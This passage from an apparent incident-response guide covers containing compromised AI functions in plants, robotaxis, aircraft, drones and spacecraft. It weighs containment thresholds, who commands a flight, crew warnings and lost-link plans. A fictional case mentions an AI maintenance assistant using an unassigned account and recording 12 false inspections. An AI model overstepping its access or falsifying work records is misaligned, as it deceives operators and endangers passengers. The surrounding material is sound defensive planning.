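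In *OT and ICS Incident Response in the Era of Living-off-the-Land Attacks*, written for the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, Parsons argues that containment does not always mean shutdown. Keeping a compromised system running under control may be safer than isolating it if staff understand the threat and have constrained it, and the threat isn't actively affecting the physical process.

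The last of those conditions is hard to confirm because, as Koelemij points out, a plant can look normal after an attacker has disabled a safeguard. Before deciding to keep the plant running, staff should test the safeguards they would need if the threat turned out to be worse than they thought.

### Robotaxis that stopped in traffic

Shutting down a road vehicle can endanger its passengers if it stops in moving traffic, even though a stationary car can't run into anything. On the evening of 31 March 2026, more than 100 driverless taxis operated by the Chinese company Baidu stopped in Wuhan. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Passengers stranded in moving traffic after robotaxi outage in China’s Wuhan* (2026), some stopped in the middle lane of an elevated ring road for fast traffic, with vehicles passing on both sides. Some passengers were afraid to get out. One passenger saw an on-screen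 message that staff would arrive in five minutes, but nobody came, and the passenger eventually got out alone.

Police reported no injuries and blamed a "system malfunction" without explaining it. The case shows that stopping can leave people in danger, and that the danger depends on where the vehicle is. A security team that sent every car a stop command would have produced much the same scene. But nothing police said suggests an attack or a security response, so the case doesn't show how often containment causes harm.

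A power cut in San Francisco in December 2025 shows why the number of vehicles matters. GSMinfo's *Згасли світлофори — і роботаксі завмерли*, a Ukrainian article, summarises public records reviewed by the magazine Fast Company. Waymo programs its robotaxis to treat a junction with dark traffic lights as one where drivers take turns. Many stopped instead, as they are programmed to do when they can't interpret a situation. They could normally ask a remote operator for help, but the operators had too many requests. The cars stopped for two minutes or longer nearly 1,600 times that day, and one delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes.

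The remote operators worked as a fallback for a few cars at a time. GSMinfo, citing George Mason University professor Missy Cummings, reports that each such delay takes about 20 minutes to resolve on average. If a company had ten people in the field, each clearing one car every 20 minutes, they would clear ten stranded cars in 20 minutes, but the last of 100 cars would wait 200 minutes. The harm from stopping a fleet can therefore grow faster than the fleet, so a team that has time may do better to contain vehicles in groups.

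Even a brief stop can cause injury. Engadget's *Robotaxis aren't always a smooth ride* cites a TechCrunch investigation that found abrupt braking was the most common cause of injury among people who test robotaxis. Contractors for Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, told TechCrunch that its software sometimes shuts down and brings the car to a sudden, dangerous stop. Part-IS requires control over how a system fails, and robotaxi designers should similarly decide beforehand whether the car will stop where it is, pull over or drive slowly to the next exit.

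### A threshold for acting

A team that has checked an action still has to decide whether the evidence justifies it. Let *p* be the probability that the compromise is real, *B* the harm that containing now averts if it is real, and *C* the harm that containing now adds if it is not. (In the earlier rule for isolating a laptop, *C* stood for the harm from an altered file. It has a different meaning here.) Containing now is better than doing nothing when

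*p* × *B* > (1 − *p*) × *C*

which is the same as

*p* > *C* ÷ (*B* + *C*)

With *B* = 9 and *C* = 1, the threshold is 1 ÷ 10, or 10%. The team should contain the compromise even though it thinks a false alarm is much more likely, because failing to act on a real compromise does nine times as much harm as acting on a false alarm.

*B* is the harm an uncontained compromise would do minus the harm done by containing it. If an uncontained compromise would do 10 units of harm and containment does 1 unit, *B* is 9. If the attacker has also damaged the fallback, so that containing a real compromise does 6 units of harm, *B* falls to 4 and the threshold rises to 20%.

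The rule compares one action with doing nothing, but a team can usually choose among several. The next table applies the rule to three actions, using invented figures.

| Action | *B* | *C* | Better than doing nothing above | Best of the three when *p* is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freeze updates | 2 | 0.01 | 0.5% | 0.5% to 4.5% |
| Limit the function's authority | 6 | 0.2 | 3.2% | 4.5% to 21% |
| Withdraw the function at once | 9 | 1 | 10% | Above 21% |

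The last column comes from comparing *p* × *B* − (1 − *p*) × *C* for each action. At a probability of 15%, withdrawing the function is better than doing nothing, but limiting its authority is better than either. The 10% threshold for withdrawal is therefore too low whenever a milder action would avert most of the harm. If the function's authority can't be limited, withdrawal becomes the best remaining action once the probability reaches about 12%.

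### Waiting for a safer phase

The team can also take the same action later. Suppose an AI function sets the speed of a driverless train that is in a tunnel, two minutes from a station. Stopping at once would leave the passengers in the tunnel. Waiting to stop at the station would cause far less trouble, but the function would stay in control for two more minutes.

Let *B*′ and *C*′ be the values of *B* and *C* if the team waits. Containing now is better than waiting when

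*p* × (*B* − *B*′) > (1 − *p*) × (*C* − *C*′)

Suppose waiting lowers *B* from 9 to 8, because an attacker might cause a collision in those two minutes, and lowers *C* from 1 to 0.1. Stopping in the tunnel is then right only if *p* is above 47%, while stopping at the station is better than doing nothing if *p* is above 1.2%. Between those values, the team should let the train reach the station and stop it there.

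The result depends heavily on how dangerous the two minutes are. If waiting lowered *B* to 5, the team should stop the train in the tunnel at any probability above 18%. Waiting could also bring new evidence. Under the first set of figures, if the team is certain to know whether the compromise is real by the time the train arrives, it can cancel a needless stop, and the threshold for stopping in the tunnel rises slightly, from 47% to 50%.

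The team can wait only if it can still complete the containment before the time to hazard runs out. Koelemij uses an earlier limit, the operator intervention window, which closes when the process reaches a condition that should trigger an automatic safeguard. This limit is sensible during an attack because the attacker may have disabled the safeguard. The team should also decide at the start what would end the wait early. For the train, any unexplained change of speed would be a good reason to stop at once.

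### If the probability is only a guess

Many safety engineers would object to putting a number on *p* because attacks on landing models are too rare to give a reliable rate, and attackers can change their tactics. An estimate of 10% may be one person's hunch, but the formula can make it look like a measurement.

A team can decide without the number by writing down the worst credible outcome of each action and choosing the action whose worst outcome is least bad. In the example with *B* = 9 and *C* = 1, the worst outcome of containing is 1 unit of harm and the worst outcome of doing nothing is 10, so the team contains. This fits EASA's advice to plan containment around the potential worst-case effect.

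The method has two weaknesses. It ignores the strength of the evidence, so a vague rumour would lead to the same action as a confession from the attacker. It also cannot choose between actions whose worst outcomes are equally bad. If doing nothing and disconnecting the function at the wrong moment could both end in a crash, the team must still estimate which is more likely to cause one.

Comparing regrets is a common refinement, but it still relies on a guess at *p*. A choice's regret is how much worse it could turn out than the best choice would have been. The regret from containing a false alarm is *C*, and the regret from ignoring a real compromise is *B*, so the team contains whenever *B* is larger than *C*. The probability rule gives the same answer when *p* is 50%, so comparing regrets implicitly treats an attack and a false alarm as equally likely.

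The probability rule is more useful than the objection suggests, because the team only needs to know whether *p* is above or below the threshold. Suppose three people at the fictional airline put *p* at 5%, 15% and 40%. They disagree about whether to withdraw the function, because the threshold for withdrawing it is 10% or more. They can still agree to limit its authority, which is better than doing nothing whenever *p* is above 3.2%.

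*C* is often the easiest of the three numbers to estimate, because operators routinely withdraw equipment for ordinary faults and have records of the resulting diversions, delays and injuries. An airline that doesn't trust its estimate of *p* can work on lowering *C*, which makes the decision less sensitive to that estimate. Worst-case comparison works well for writing a pre-authorised card, when nobody has evidence to weigh yet. During an incident, a team that ignored its evidence would choose disruptive actions for weak reasons.

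### Safety responses that open new routes for attack

The decision rule treats *B* and *C* as fixed, but a response can change what the attacker can do next. Podder, Hopkins and colleagues at Colorado State University argue in *Safety Graph* (2026) that earlier models show how an attack leads to a physical fault but end at the safety response. In practice, staff respond to a fault by connecting diagnostic equipment or putting machines into maintenance mode, which changes which computers an intruder can reach.

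The model combines three kinds of diagram that different specialists already use. An attack graph shows which steps an intruder could take and what each step requires. A fault tree shows how small failures combine into large ones. An event tree lists, in order, the safety measures that follow a fault and shows what happens if each one does or doesn't take place. All three draw on a single list of facts, such as "this computer is reachable" or "the pressure sensor has failed".

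The state of the plant, *s*, is the set of facts that are true at a given moment. Each attack step, fault or safety measure *a* has conditions pre(*a*) that must be true before it can happen, facts add(*a*) that it makes true, and facts del(*a*) that it makes false. If the conditions hold, the new state is

*s*′ = (*s* \ del(*a*)) ∪ add(*a*)

where \ removes facts from the set and ∪ adds them. A safety measure can therefore add a fact that a later attack needs. A planning program searches for a sequence of events that ends in a chosen disaster. Podder and colleagues prove that each sequence it finds is a valid path in the model, and that each path in the model corresponds to a sequence the program can find.

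The method was tested on a simulation of the Tennessee Eastman process, a chemical plant that researchers often use as a benchmark. The simulated plant ran alongside a small network of virtual machines. The model contained 32 faults and about 190 safety measures, five or six for each fault. The test was meant to determine whether an intruder who already had access to the office side of the network could cause the reactor to rupture.

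When the model included only attacks and faults, the program found that an intruder could cause a pressure fault but had no route to a rupture. When Podder and colleagues added the safety responses, the program found a route. Under the procedure for a failed pressure sensor, staff check the controller's program from an engineering workstation. That workstation had been off the network, and connecting it for the check gave the intruder access to it. The response could still look like a normal recovery to the operators.

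In the model, the route disappeared when the operator skipped the check. Skipping it would be a poor remedy in a real plant, because the check may be the only way to discover that someone has altered the controller. Podder and colleagues recommend isolating the workstation during diagnosis or adding security controls to it. After they changed the model to match, the earlier sequence no longer worked.

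This is good evidence that such routes can exist, but it doesn't show how common they are. It comes from one simulated plant and covers only known software vulnerabilities. The method finds possible routes but doesn't estimate how likely they are. It also assumes that the plant's configuration stays the same during the analysis and that each safety measure has a predictable result, but people improvise in real emergencies. Experts had to make sure that the three diagrams described the same facts in the same terms, which would be a lot of work at a large site. The program solved the plant's model in 0.8 seconds, but in tests on larger models, doubling the sequence length made the analysis take about eight times as long. The method is therefore useful for checking procedures in advance but won't help much during an incident.

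The fictional airline's triage procedure may have the same kind of flaw. An engineer connects a laptop to a suspect aircraft to copy the model file. If the engineer then connects the laptop to the next aircraft, or to the office network to send the file to the supplier, the check has created a new connection. The airline could use a laptop that never joins the network, make the laptop's connection to the aircraft read-only and keep separate laptops for suspect and unaffected aircraft. The safety manager and the security team should look for such connections in every response procedure, because the safety manager knows what the procedure requires and the security team knows what an intruder could do with it.

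### When a security tool may act without a person

Security products can isolate a computer or block an account within seconds of an alarm, and NIST's general guide suggests that organisations consider letting them do so. For industrial plants, however, Koelemij says the security team must not isolate or reboot systems, block traffic or disable accounts unless operations has authorised the action and the team understands how it affects controls, alarms and safeguards. Parsons also lists automated shutdowns among the actions that can create unsafe conditions.

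The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because operations staff can authorise actions in advance. The fictional airline's card already lets the security operations centre stop the distribution of model files without asking anyone, and a tool could do the same faster.

Deciding what else a tool may do is harder, but the decision rule helps. In the earlier example of a landing monitor, slightly less than 1% of alarms meant an attack. If a security tool's alarms are about as reliable, the invented figures above would justify freezing updates on a single alarm, since the threshold for that is 0.5%. A single alarm wouldn't justify limiting the function's authority or withdrawing it, since those thresholds are 3.2% and 10%. Those actions need more evidence, which usually means a person has to check.

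A low false-alarm rate can still produce frequent mistakes. A tool that checks 40 aircraft once a minute makes 57,600 checks a day, so one false alarm per million checks means one about every 17 days. That would be a nuisance if each false alarm triggered a freeze, but unacceptable if each one disconnected an aircraft in flight. An attacker who learns what triggers the tool can also set it off deliberately and make the airline cut its own links.

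The on-board monitors described earlier also act automatically, but they measure what the aircraft is doing. A security tool on the ground inspects files and network traffic, so it may provide strong evidence that a file has been altered but no information about whether the aircraft is at 30,000 feet or 300. If people would be too slow to prevent an accident, the automatic action should come from a monitor that designers have verified for that purpose.

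An airline could let a security tool act alone if it meets these conditions:

- The safety manager has verified the action for every phase in which the tool could trigger it.
- Operations staff can reverse the action within minutes, even if the tool has failed or an attacker controls it.
- The tool can affect only a small number of vehicles before it has to wait for a person.
- The operations controller hears about the action as soon as it happens.

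Containment is harder at a remote site because nobody is there to make decisions or repair a mistake. Stouffer and colleagues, like the transit guidance, suggest shutting down equipment there remotely. That works for a pump that can safely stand idle for a day, but it could be dangerous for a tunnel ventilation fan. The designer might instead have the fan run at a fixed speed and ignore commands from the network.

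AI agents on office systems are better candidates for automatic containment. A tool could suspend the maintenance assistant's right to change records as soon as it used an account not assigned to it. This would delay work orders, but an engineer could restore the right in a minute if the alarm was false. In the fictional case, the suspension might have stopped the assistant after the first of its 12 false inspections, leaving the operations controller with only one aircraft to hold.

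## Containing a compromise in flight and across an aircraft fleet

An airline can suspend an AI assistant used in its offices or hold a parked aircraft without involving a flight crew. Once an aircraft is in the air, usually only its pilots can disconnect a suspect function and land without it. American and European rules also put the captain in command. The security team can therefore tell the crew what it knows through the airline's operations control staff, but it can't tell the crew how to fly.

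### Who commands the aircraft

*Subpart T—Flight Operations*, in the online edition of the US federal regulations (eCFR), makes airlines responsible for operational control of their flights. After the captain and a dispatcher have released a scheduled flight, the dispatcher monitors it, gives the crew the information they need for safety, and cancels or replans the flight if either the captain or the dispatcher thinks it can't continue safely as planned. A dispatcher who learns of an emergency that needs an immediate decision must tell the captain, find out what the captain decides and have the decision recorded.

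The FAA (2010), the American aviation regulator, said in a legal interpretation that a dispatcher can't declare an emergency against the captain's decision, and may act alone only when unable to communicate with the captain. A security analyst has no role in operational control under these rules, and can hardly have more power over a flight than a dispatcher does.

The FAA's *Part 121 Air Carrier Operational Control* (2016), which describes one accepted way of meeting the rules, says that people without operational control authority should not impede those who have it. The guide followed a fatal accident in January 2000, after which investigators wanted airlines to stop suggesting that crews continue a flight to keep to the schedule. The guide mainly addresses commercial pressure and doesn't discuss cybersecurity, but its wording is broad enough to cover a security team that wants a function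 disconnected.

In the EU, *Organisation Requirements for Air Operations* (2018) requires each airline to maintain a system for exercising operational control. EASA's *AMC and GM to Part-ORO* (2022) explains that the system doesn't require licensed dispatchers, but if the airline monitors flights in progress, trained flight operations officers or dispatchers should do so. The suggested training covers sabotage and unlawful interference but doesn't list compromised software, so an airline would have to add it. The British version of the guidance, the CAA's *AMC1 ORO.GEN.110(c) Operator responsibilities*, says the operations manual should describe who is responsible for starting, continuing, ending or diverting each flight. A security team at a European airline should look there to find out whom to call.

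The captain's authority is much the same as in America. *CAT.GEN.MPA.105 Responsibilities of the commander* (2018) gives the captain authority to issue all commands and take any appropriate action to keep the aircraft and the people on board safe.

The airline still has considerable power before departure. American rules require it to restrict or suspend scheduled operations when it knows of a hazardous condition, until the hazard is corrected. People on the ground can therefore stop a flight from departing, but after departure they mostly have to work through the captain. American rules also bar almost everyone except qualified pilots from manipulating an aircraft's controls in flight. It is debatable whether disabling a landing model over a data link counts as manipulating the controls, but doing so at 600 feet could have much the same effect on the aircraft.

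### Getting a warning to the crew

At the fictional airline, a security analyst confirms the supplier's message and calls the operations controller. Maintenance control, the office that tracks the condition of each aircraft in real time, supplies the list of aircraft with release 4.2. The dispatchers then contact the crews.

The message has to change on the way. "The supplier's signing server is compromised" is useful to an analyst, but a pilot can't act on it. The crew might get this instead:

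> The landing guidance model may steer wrongly near the ground. Do not use it. Plan an ILS or visual landing. Do not rely on the model's monitor to warn you. No other system is known to be affected. Acknowledge by 14:20. Call dispatch by voice if you cannot comply.

(ILS is the instrument landing system.) The message names the function as the crew knows it, describes the possible effect and gives an action with a deadline. It mentions the monitor because the same server may have signed the monitor's software. "No other system known to be affected" is more accurate than "no other system affected" because at 14:12 nobody has checked the other systems.

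Airlines send many such messages as text over a data link called ACARS. Ordinary ACARS messages carry no cryptographic proof of who sent them, so the crew can't rely on a warning if the attacker may have access to the link. In its guidance on charter and other supplemental flights, the FAA accepts data links for routine communication but considers fast voice communication vital in an emergency. A caller can also impersonate a dispatcher, so the crew could ask for a code from the paperwork they received before departure. The airline would need to keep that code out of the flight-planning system, because an intruder in that system might read it.

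How much proof the crew needs before acting on a message should depend on how much harm a forged one could do. A false instruction to land without the model does little harm in clear weather, so the crew can follow it first and check later. A false message that the model is safe again could cause an accident. The airline could adopt a rule that no message restores a suspect function during a flight, so that forging one would have no effect. The potential harm from a false instruction to divert falls between these two cases and justifies a voice call to confirm the instruction.

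If a crew doesn't respond to a warning, the dispatcher should try another channel before assuming they ignored it, because the message may not have reached them. EASA's safety bulletin *Global Navigation Satellite System Outage and Alterations* (2026) lists discarded data-link messages from air traffic controllers among the effects of false satellite signals, which can disrupt an aircraft's clock.

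Crew workload also limits when a warning is useful. American rules limit crews to duties needed for safe operation during taxi, take-off, landing and all other flight below 10,000 feet except cruise. A safety warning is allowed, but it can still distract a pilot at the wrong moment. The fictional airline's card prohibits contact below 1,000 feet, and that limit needs a margin for delay. The FAA expects an airline to be able to reach its aircraft within four minutes under normal conditions. An aircraft descending at 1,500 feet a minute loses 6,000 feet in that time, so a text sent at 7,000 feet could arrive at 1,000. Below 7,000 feet, the dispatcher should use voice, where any delay is obvious, or wait until the aircraft has landed.

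Dispatchers can also be overloaded. The FAA warns that a dispatcher handling an emergency on one flight can make mistakes on others, and advises airlines to hand those other flights to a colleague. Suppose the data link is suspect and each voice call takes three minutes. If one dispatcher starts calling the eight crews above 10,000 feet at 14:12, the last call ends at 14:36, 11 minutes after the first cruising aircraft begins its approach in the exercise described earlier. Three dispatchers would finish by 14:21. They should start with the crew that has the least time to choose another plan, which may not be the crew that lands first.

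### Choices in each phase of flight

Aerospace America, a magazine for aerospace engineers, favours a "contain first, verify fast" approach in its review of 2025 and applies it to the ransomware that hit a shared check-in system at European airports that September. The approach is sensible for check-in desks, but for an aircraft, somebody has to check the phase of flight before containing anything.

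| Phase | Aircraft in the fictional case | What to do about the landing model | Hazard to avoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parked | 17 | Hold them until maintenance has switched the model off and the flight has a plan without it | Departing for an airport where the aircraft can't land safely without the model |
| Taxiing | None | Ask the crew to stop where traffic allows, or return to the stand | A distracted crew crossing a runway |
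| Take-off | None | Say nothing until the aircraft has climbed above 10,000 feet | A startled crew abandoning a take-off at high speed |
| Cruise | 8, including 2 whose destination has no working ILS | Warn the crew and agree on a landing without the model | Using up fuel while people on the ground discuss the cause |
| Approach | 1, at 600 feet | Leave it to the pilots and the on-board monitor | Taking away guidance with seconds left |

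The parked aircraft are the simplest to deal with. Under the eCFR's *§ 121.663 Responsibility for dispatch release*, the captain and dispatcher sign the release for a scheduled flight only if both believe it can be made safely. After the supplier's warning, neither could sign for a flight that depends on release 4.2. The airline could move the 14 aircraft that don't have release 4.2 to the routes where the landing model matters most. EASA advises briefing dispatchers on current operational restrictions before they start a shift, so a dispatcher who arrives at 15:00 should hear about the hold before releasing any flights.

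An aircraft may have left its stand just before the hold. If the dispatcher can't reach the crew quickly, air traffic control can relay the request, although the FAA reserves that route for abnormal and emergency conditions. During take-off, a warning about a landing model doesn't help the crew. A warning about a function that steers the take-off itself, as in Airbus's ATTOL trials, would be relevant, but a message from the ground would be too slow.

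The aircraft at 600 feet will land in under a minute unless the crew goes around, perhaps because the model has just misbehaved. If it lands, the airline can speak to the crew once the aircraft has parked. After a go-around, the crew could be back on the approach ten minutes later with the same model guiding them, so the dispatcher should have a warning ready to send as soon as the aircraft has levelled off.

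The six cruising aircraft with ordinary destinations need only the standard warning.

### The two flights without a landing aid

The other two cruising flights need individual decisions. Suppose the first is due at 14:40 and the second at 15:20, and each can hold for 25 minutes before it must divert to another airport. Their destination has a satellite-navigation approach that allows a crew to descend to 400 feet before they must see the runway. At 14:40 the cloud base is 1,500 feet, so the first crew can fly that approach with the model off and will see the runway well before they reach 400 feet.

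Forecasters expect fog from 15:00. The second crew will probably not see the runway from 400 feet, so it should divert while still in cruise. If it flies to the destination and holds, it will burn its spare fuel waiting for the fog to clear or for the supplier to finish an investigation, and neither is likely within 25 minutes. Under American rules, the captain and the dispatcher must both agree to any amendment to the flight's release.

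Suppose the alternative airport closes too, and the second aircraft has nowhere else to land with the fuel it has left. The captain could reasonably use the suspect model. On the earlier figures, there is a 10% chance that somebody altered the file, and an altered file might malfunction on one landing in 100. The chance of a malfunction on this landing is about 1 in 1,000, which is unacceptable for routine service but much better than running out of fuel. American rules let a captain depart from normal procedures in an emergency as far as safety requires. The airline should prohibit routine use of the model but avoid disabling it remotely, because a captain may need it as a last resort.

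By the same figures, the fleet as a whole shouldn't keep using the model. If 26 aircraft each land four times a day, the fleet makes 104 landings. If the file has been altered, the chance that the model misbehaves on at least one of them is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁴, or about 65%. Since there is a 10% chance that the file has been altered, the airline would face an overall risk of about 6.5% over the next day.

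### Flying without the function

Once the flights have landed, the airline needs a legal basis for flying the same aircraft with the model off. The usual basis is the minimum equipment list, which sets out the items that may be out of order when an aircraft departs and the conditions for each. An airline writes its own list, based on a master list for the aircraft type, and the regulator approves it. *Development and Use of an Operator’s MEL, NEF Program, and CDL* (2023) explains that in the United States the FAA authorises an airline to use its list through an entry in the airline's operations specifications. Many items must be repaired within 3, 10 or 120 days.

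Using the minimum equipment list is fast because the regulator has already approved it. But it helps only if the landing model is on it, and it covers only equipment that doesn't work, whereas release 4.2 may appear to work perfectly. Engineers would first have to deactivate the model by the approved method, which shouldn't rely on a menu in the computer that is running the suspect file. The list also applies only to departures. If something stops working in flight, the crew follows the procedures in the airline's manual.

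Another problem arises when an aircraft has two faults. The list might allow departure with a broken ILS receiver on condition that the landing model works. With the model off, that permission no longer makes sense. Similarly, EASA says that before a flight into an area with satellite navigation interference, airlines should check that the backup navigation systems work and that any substitute for a broken system doesn't need satellite signals. EASA allows an exception for one flight to a place where engineers can make the repair.

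The table compares the list with the other instruments. The speeds are estimates, except that the equipment list is already in force.

| Instrument | Who issues it | How soon it could apply | What it could do about release 4.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum equipment list | The airline, with the regulator's approval | At the next departure, after deactivation | Let aircraft fly with the model off |
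| Operator bulletin | The airline | Within minutes or hours | Tell all crews not to use the model |
| Flight manual limitation | The design approval holder, with the regulator's approval | Days or longer, unless a regulator orders it | Prohibit the model below a certain height |
| Emergency airworthiness directive | The regulator | Usually days | Oblige every affected airline to switch the model off or inspect it |
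| Grounding | The airline for its own fleet; the regulator for everyone | At once for the airline; hours or days for the regulator | Stop all flights by affected aircraft |

An operator bulletin can be stricter than the flight manual, but it can't permit what the manual forbids. American airlines must notify operations staff of each change in equipment and procedures. In the EU, EASA's *ORO.MLR.100 Operations manual* requires airlines to tell staff about changes relevant to their duties and to send certain amendments to the authority in advance. An urgent safety amendment can take effect at once if the airline has applied for any approval it needs. A bulletin, together with calls to crews, is therefore the airline's best way to respond on Monday afternoon.

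The regulator's legal instruments matter more when several airlines use the same release. European law has separate procedures for directives on aircraft design and for safety directives to operators. The CAA's *ARO.GEN.135 Immediate reaction to a safety problem*, the British version of the rule for operators, requires the authority to take adequate measures and immediately notify those who must comply. The duty to notify doesn't limit how long the authority may take to decide.

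The two Boeing 737 MAX accidents suggest how long regulators may take to act across a fleet. Neither involved an attack, but in both a flight-control function acted on false data from one sensor. The first aircraft crashed on 29 October 2018. On 7 November the FAA issued an emergency directive that gave airlines three days to add a crew procedure to the flight manual but left the function active. The second aircraft crashed on 10 March 2019. EASA suspended flights by the type on 12 March, and the FAA did so on 13 March. Regulators therefore took two to nine days to act, even with a crash as evidence that something was wrong. They might take longer if the only evidence were a message that a file may have been altered. The accidents also show the danger of leaving a suspect function connected and relying on a new procedure to protect the crew.

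### Satellite-navigation interference

Attacks on landing models are hypothetical, but airlines already deal with false satellite signals every week. Interference takes two forms. Jamming drowns out the satellite signals so the receiver loses its position, and crews usually notice quickly. Spoofing replaces them with counterfeit signals, so the receiver calculates a wrong position or time without any obvious failure. EASA considers spoofing the greater safety risk because it is harder to detect.

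The worst side effects come from the terrain warning system, which compares the aircraft's position and path with a map of the ground and warns the crew to pull up if a collision looks imminent. If the position is false, the system can calculate that the aircraft is beside a mountain that is really 100 kilometres away. EASA reports false "pull up" warnings in cruise, descent, approach and landing, some of which led crews to climb steeply without coordinating with air traffic control. Terrain warnings take priority over traffic warnings, so the crew may not hear a warning about another aircraft above them as they climb.

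Many aircraft have a switch that inhibits the map-based warnings, which stops the false alarms but also removes protection against flying into real terrain. How dangerous this is depends on the phase of flight. At 35,000 feet a terrain warning must be false if the altimeter is right, because the highest mountain is about 29,000 feet. Near the ground the crew can't be sure. Suppose, using invented figures, that only one warning in 1,000 during approaches in an affected area is genuine, that ignoring a genuine one causes a crash, and that a needless climb leads to a collision one time in 100,000. Obeying every warning is then about 100 times safer than ignoring them all.

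A crew that inhibits the terrain warnings in cruise must remember to restore them before descending, and restoring them may not help. EASA notes that false positions can persist after an aircraft leaves the affected area and can appear later, for example during the approach. In its bulletin, EASA tells airlines to assess how losing satellite navigation would affect the terrain system and to follow the manufacturers' instructions for each aircraft type. It doesn't give a general instruction to inhibit the warnings.

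EASA published the fourth revision of the bulletin on 3 July 2026, and it also asks airlines to:

- plan routes through affected areas with procedures that don't need satellite navigation, wherever possible
- carry fuel for longer approaches and holding
- have crews check position and time against sources other than satellites
- consider cockpit maps of recent interference, which help crews to anticipate it but don't show its present state

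For this revision, EASA drew on the first results of its joint task force with EUROCONTROL, the European air traffic organisation. EASA also published a joint plan with the International Air Transport Association, the airlines' trade body, in June 2025. Aerospace America reported that the plan was reaching operational briefings by the end of that year.

All of this guidance is voluntary. EASA decided that interference is not currently an "unsafe condition" that would justify an airworthiness directive or a safety directive, though it may reconsider. An airline with a suspect AI function therefore shouldn't assume that a regulator will treat every serious security problem as grounds for a mandatory order.

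The available figures show that interference is widespread but do not measure how often it endangers a flight. EASA's table dated 25 November 2026 lists 43 flight information regions (the blocks into which authorities divide airspace) as affected in the preceding seven days and 49 in the preceding 30. It marks six of the 43 for spoofing. EASA compiles the table mainly from the accuracy value that aircraft broadcast with their position, which runs from 0 (uncertain by more than 20 nautical miles) to 11 (within 7.5 metres). It treats 7 as the boundary between good and bad values, and averages the daily share of aircraft with bad ones. To detect spoofing, it looks for positions so far apart that the aircraft could not physically have flown between them.

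The table lists each region once, however many flights had trouble there. Counts of reports would have a different bias, because EASA asks airlines to report every spoofing event but lets them leave out jamming that had no effect on safety.

### What air traffic control can do

Air traffic controllers keep aircraft apart and can guide a crew that has lost its own navigation, but they can't see which software an aircraft carries. They need to know what the aircraft can't do. For the fictional airline's flights, "unable to use automatic landing, request long final approach" is more useful than an explanation of the signing server. Under American rules, a captain or dispatcher who uses emergency powers must keep air traffic control informed of the flight's progress.

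EASA's bulletin contains standard phrases for interference with global navigation satellite systems (GNSS). A pilot who climbs in response to a suspect terrain warning can report a "GNSS pull up" and the aircraft's altitude. The controller can then warn other traffic that a terrain-alert climb is in progress. No equivalent phrase exists for a compromised AI function, so crews would have to describe its effect in plain words.

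Controllers can also give a crew headings to fly, which is called vectoring. EASA asks controllers to be ready to vector aircraft for as long as necessary, using radar or other surveillance that is independent of the false signals. Some surveillance depends on positions that aircraft broadcast, which interference can corrupt. Interference can also affect ground equipment that gets its time from satellites. The airline should ask in advance which of its destinations can offer vectoring without satellite data.

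Capacity becomes a problem if many aircraft lose the same function at once. Suppose 12 aircraft from several airlines have to divert to one airport, which can accept one extra arrival every five minutes. If each aircraft can hold for 25 minutes and the first lands immediately, six can land in time. The other six need a different airport, and their crews should know that before they join the queue. No airline can see this problem from its own control centre. EASA therefore asks air traffic units to reassess regularly how many aircraft they can handle during interference and whether the distances between aircraft are still adequate. The same reassessment would be sensible during a fleet-wide software incident.

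### Uncrewed aircraft and the lost link

A pilot on the ground controls an uncrewed aircraft through a command link. If an attacker may be using the link, cutting it seems the obvious way to contain the compromise. The aircraft then follows its lost-link procedure, a stored plan for what to do when commands stop. After a set delay, it might circle and wait for the link to return, fly home by a stored route, or land at a prepared site. Some aircraft can also end the flight deliberately in an empty area.

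An attacker who got into the control station may have changed the plan before anyone noticed. Cutting the link would then start the attacker's route and leave the pilot unable to correct it. The aircraft's own software has to be trustworthy too, including any AI function that chooses the route or the landing site, because that function is part of the fallback. A stored route is also of little use if the aircraft follows it by satellite navigation where signals are being spoofed.

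Before cutting the link, the team should compare the plan on board with a copy from records that the control station can't edit. Reading the plan back through a compromised station is unreliable because the attacker can control what it displays. A second control station with separate keys would give a more reliable reading. It might also make cutting the link unnecessary, since the pilot could take over from the second station and shut out the suspect one.

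Checking takes time that the aircraft may not have. Suppose a delivery drone is 20 kilometres from home and flying away at 80 kilometres an hour, with 50 minutes of battery left. Returning now would take 15 minutes. After *m* more minutes, returning would take 15 + *m* minutes and the battery would have 50 − *m* left. With a five-minute reserve, the drone can still get home if

15 + *m* + 5 ≤ 50 − *m*

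which gives *m* ≤ 15. Each minute of discussion costs two minutes of margin, because the drone uses battery and also gets farther away. If the pilot can still control it, ordering it to circle or turn towards home buys time, provided that the team trusts it to obey.

Air traffic control needs the drone's stored route before the link is cut, because afterwards nobody can tell the drone to avoid other traffic. Cutting the links to a whole fleet could also send 30 drones to the same landing site at once, so the operator should stagger the cuts or assign the drones different sites in advance. An attacker can also force a lost link by jamming the radio signal, without access to the control station. The stored plan must therefore be safe on every flight, even when the security team has no reason to cut the link. In August 2025 the FAA proposed rules for drones that fly beyond the pilot's sight,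 and Aerospace America describes cybersecurity as running through the whole proposal.

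## Containing a compromise on a spacecraft

A satellite in low orbit may be out of contact for much of every day, so it routinely has to operate alone, whereas a drone follows its lost-link plan only when something has gone wrong. If the satellite's software detects a serious problem, it normally enters safe mode and waits for operators to investigate. Engineers developed safe mode for faulty equipment, and it is a weaker defence against an attacker. It has also destroyed a Japanese satellite when no attacker was involved.

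### Why a spacecraft is harder to contain

A mistake during containment may be permanent on most satellites, because engineers cannot connect their own equipment to them as they can to an aircraft, which lands within hours. In *SatBleed*, Planta, Rederlechner and colleagues (2026) examined commercial communication modules for small satellites. They warn that a faulty update to such a module can permanently cut the link to the ground. An operator may therefore have to leave a known weakness in place until engineers have tested the fix on a copy of the satellite.

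A ground station can reach a satellite in low orbit only while the satellite is above the station's horizon. These passes last a few minutes and come several times a day. Adding ground stations shortens the gaps between contacts, as do radio links between satellites, which let one satellite relay commands to another that is out of range.

Distance causes a different delay, because radio signals can take about 22 minutes to travel between Earth and Mars. If a Mars orbiter reports that it will fire its engine in 40 minutes, the message may reach Earth with 18 minutes left, and a cancel command sent immediately would arrive four minutes after the burn had started.

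A spacecraft has to maintain its power, temperature and pointing throughout the incident response. If it turns its solar panels away from the sun, the battery drains, the heaters stop and the radio eventually fails. Unlike an office server, a satellite that shuts down may not restart. Hammadeh, Lüdtke and Felderer, in *Securing Space Systems*, therefore put safety and availability ahead of secrecy and reject any response that risks shutting the satellite down.

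Triage is harder too. Kaczmarek points out that radiation can corrupt an AI system's data in ways that look like a cyberattack, and nobody can remove the computer to inspect it.

### What safe mode does

The details differ between spacecraft, but a typical sequence has five steps.

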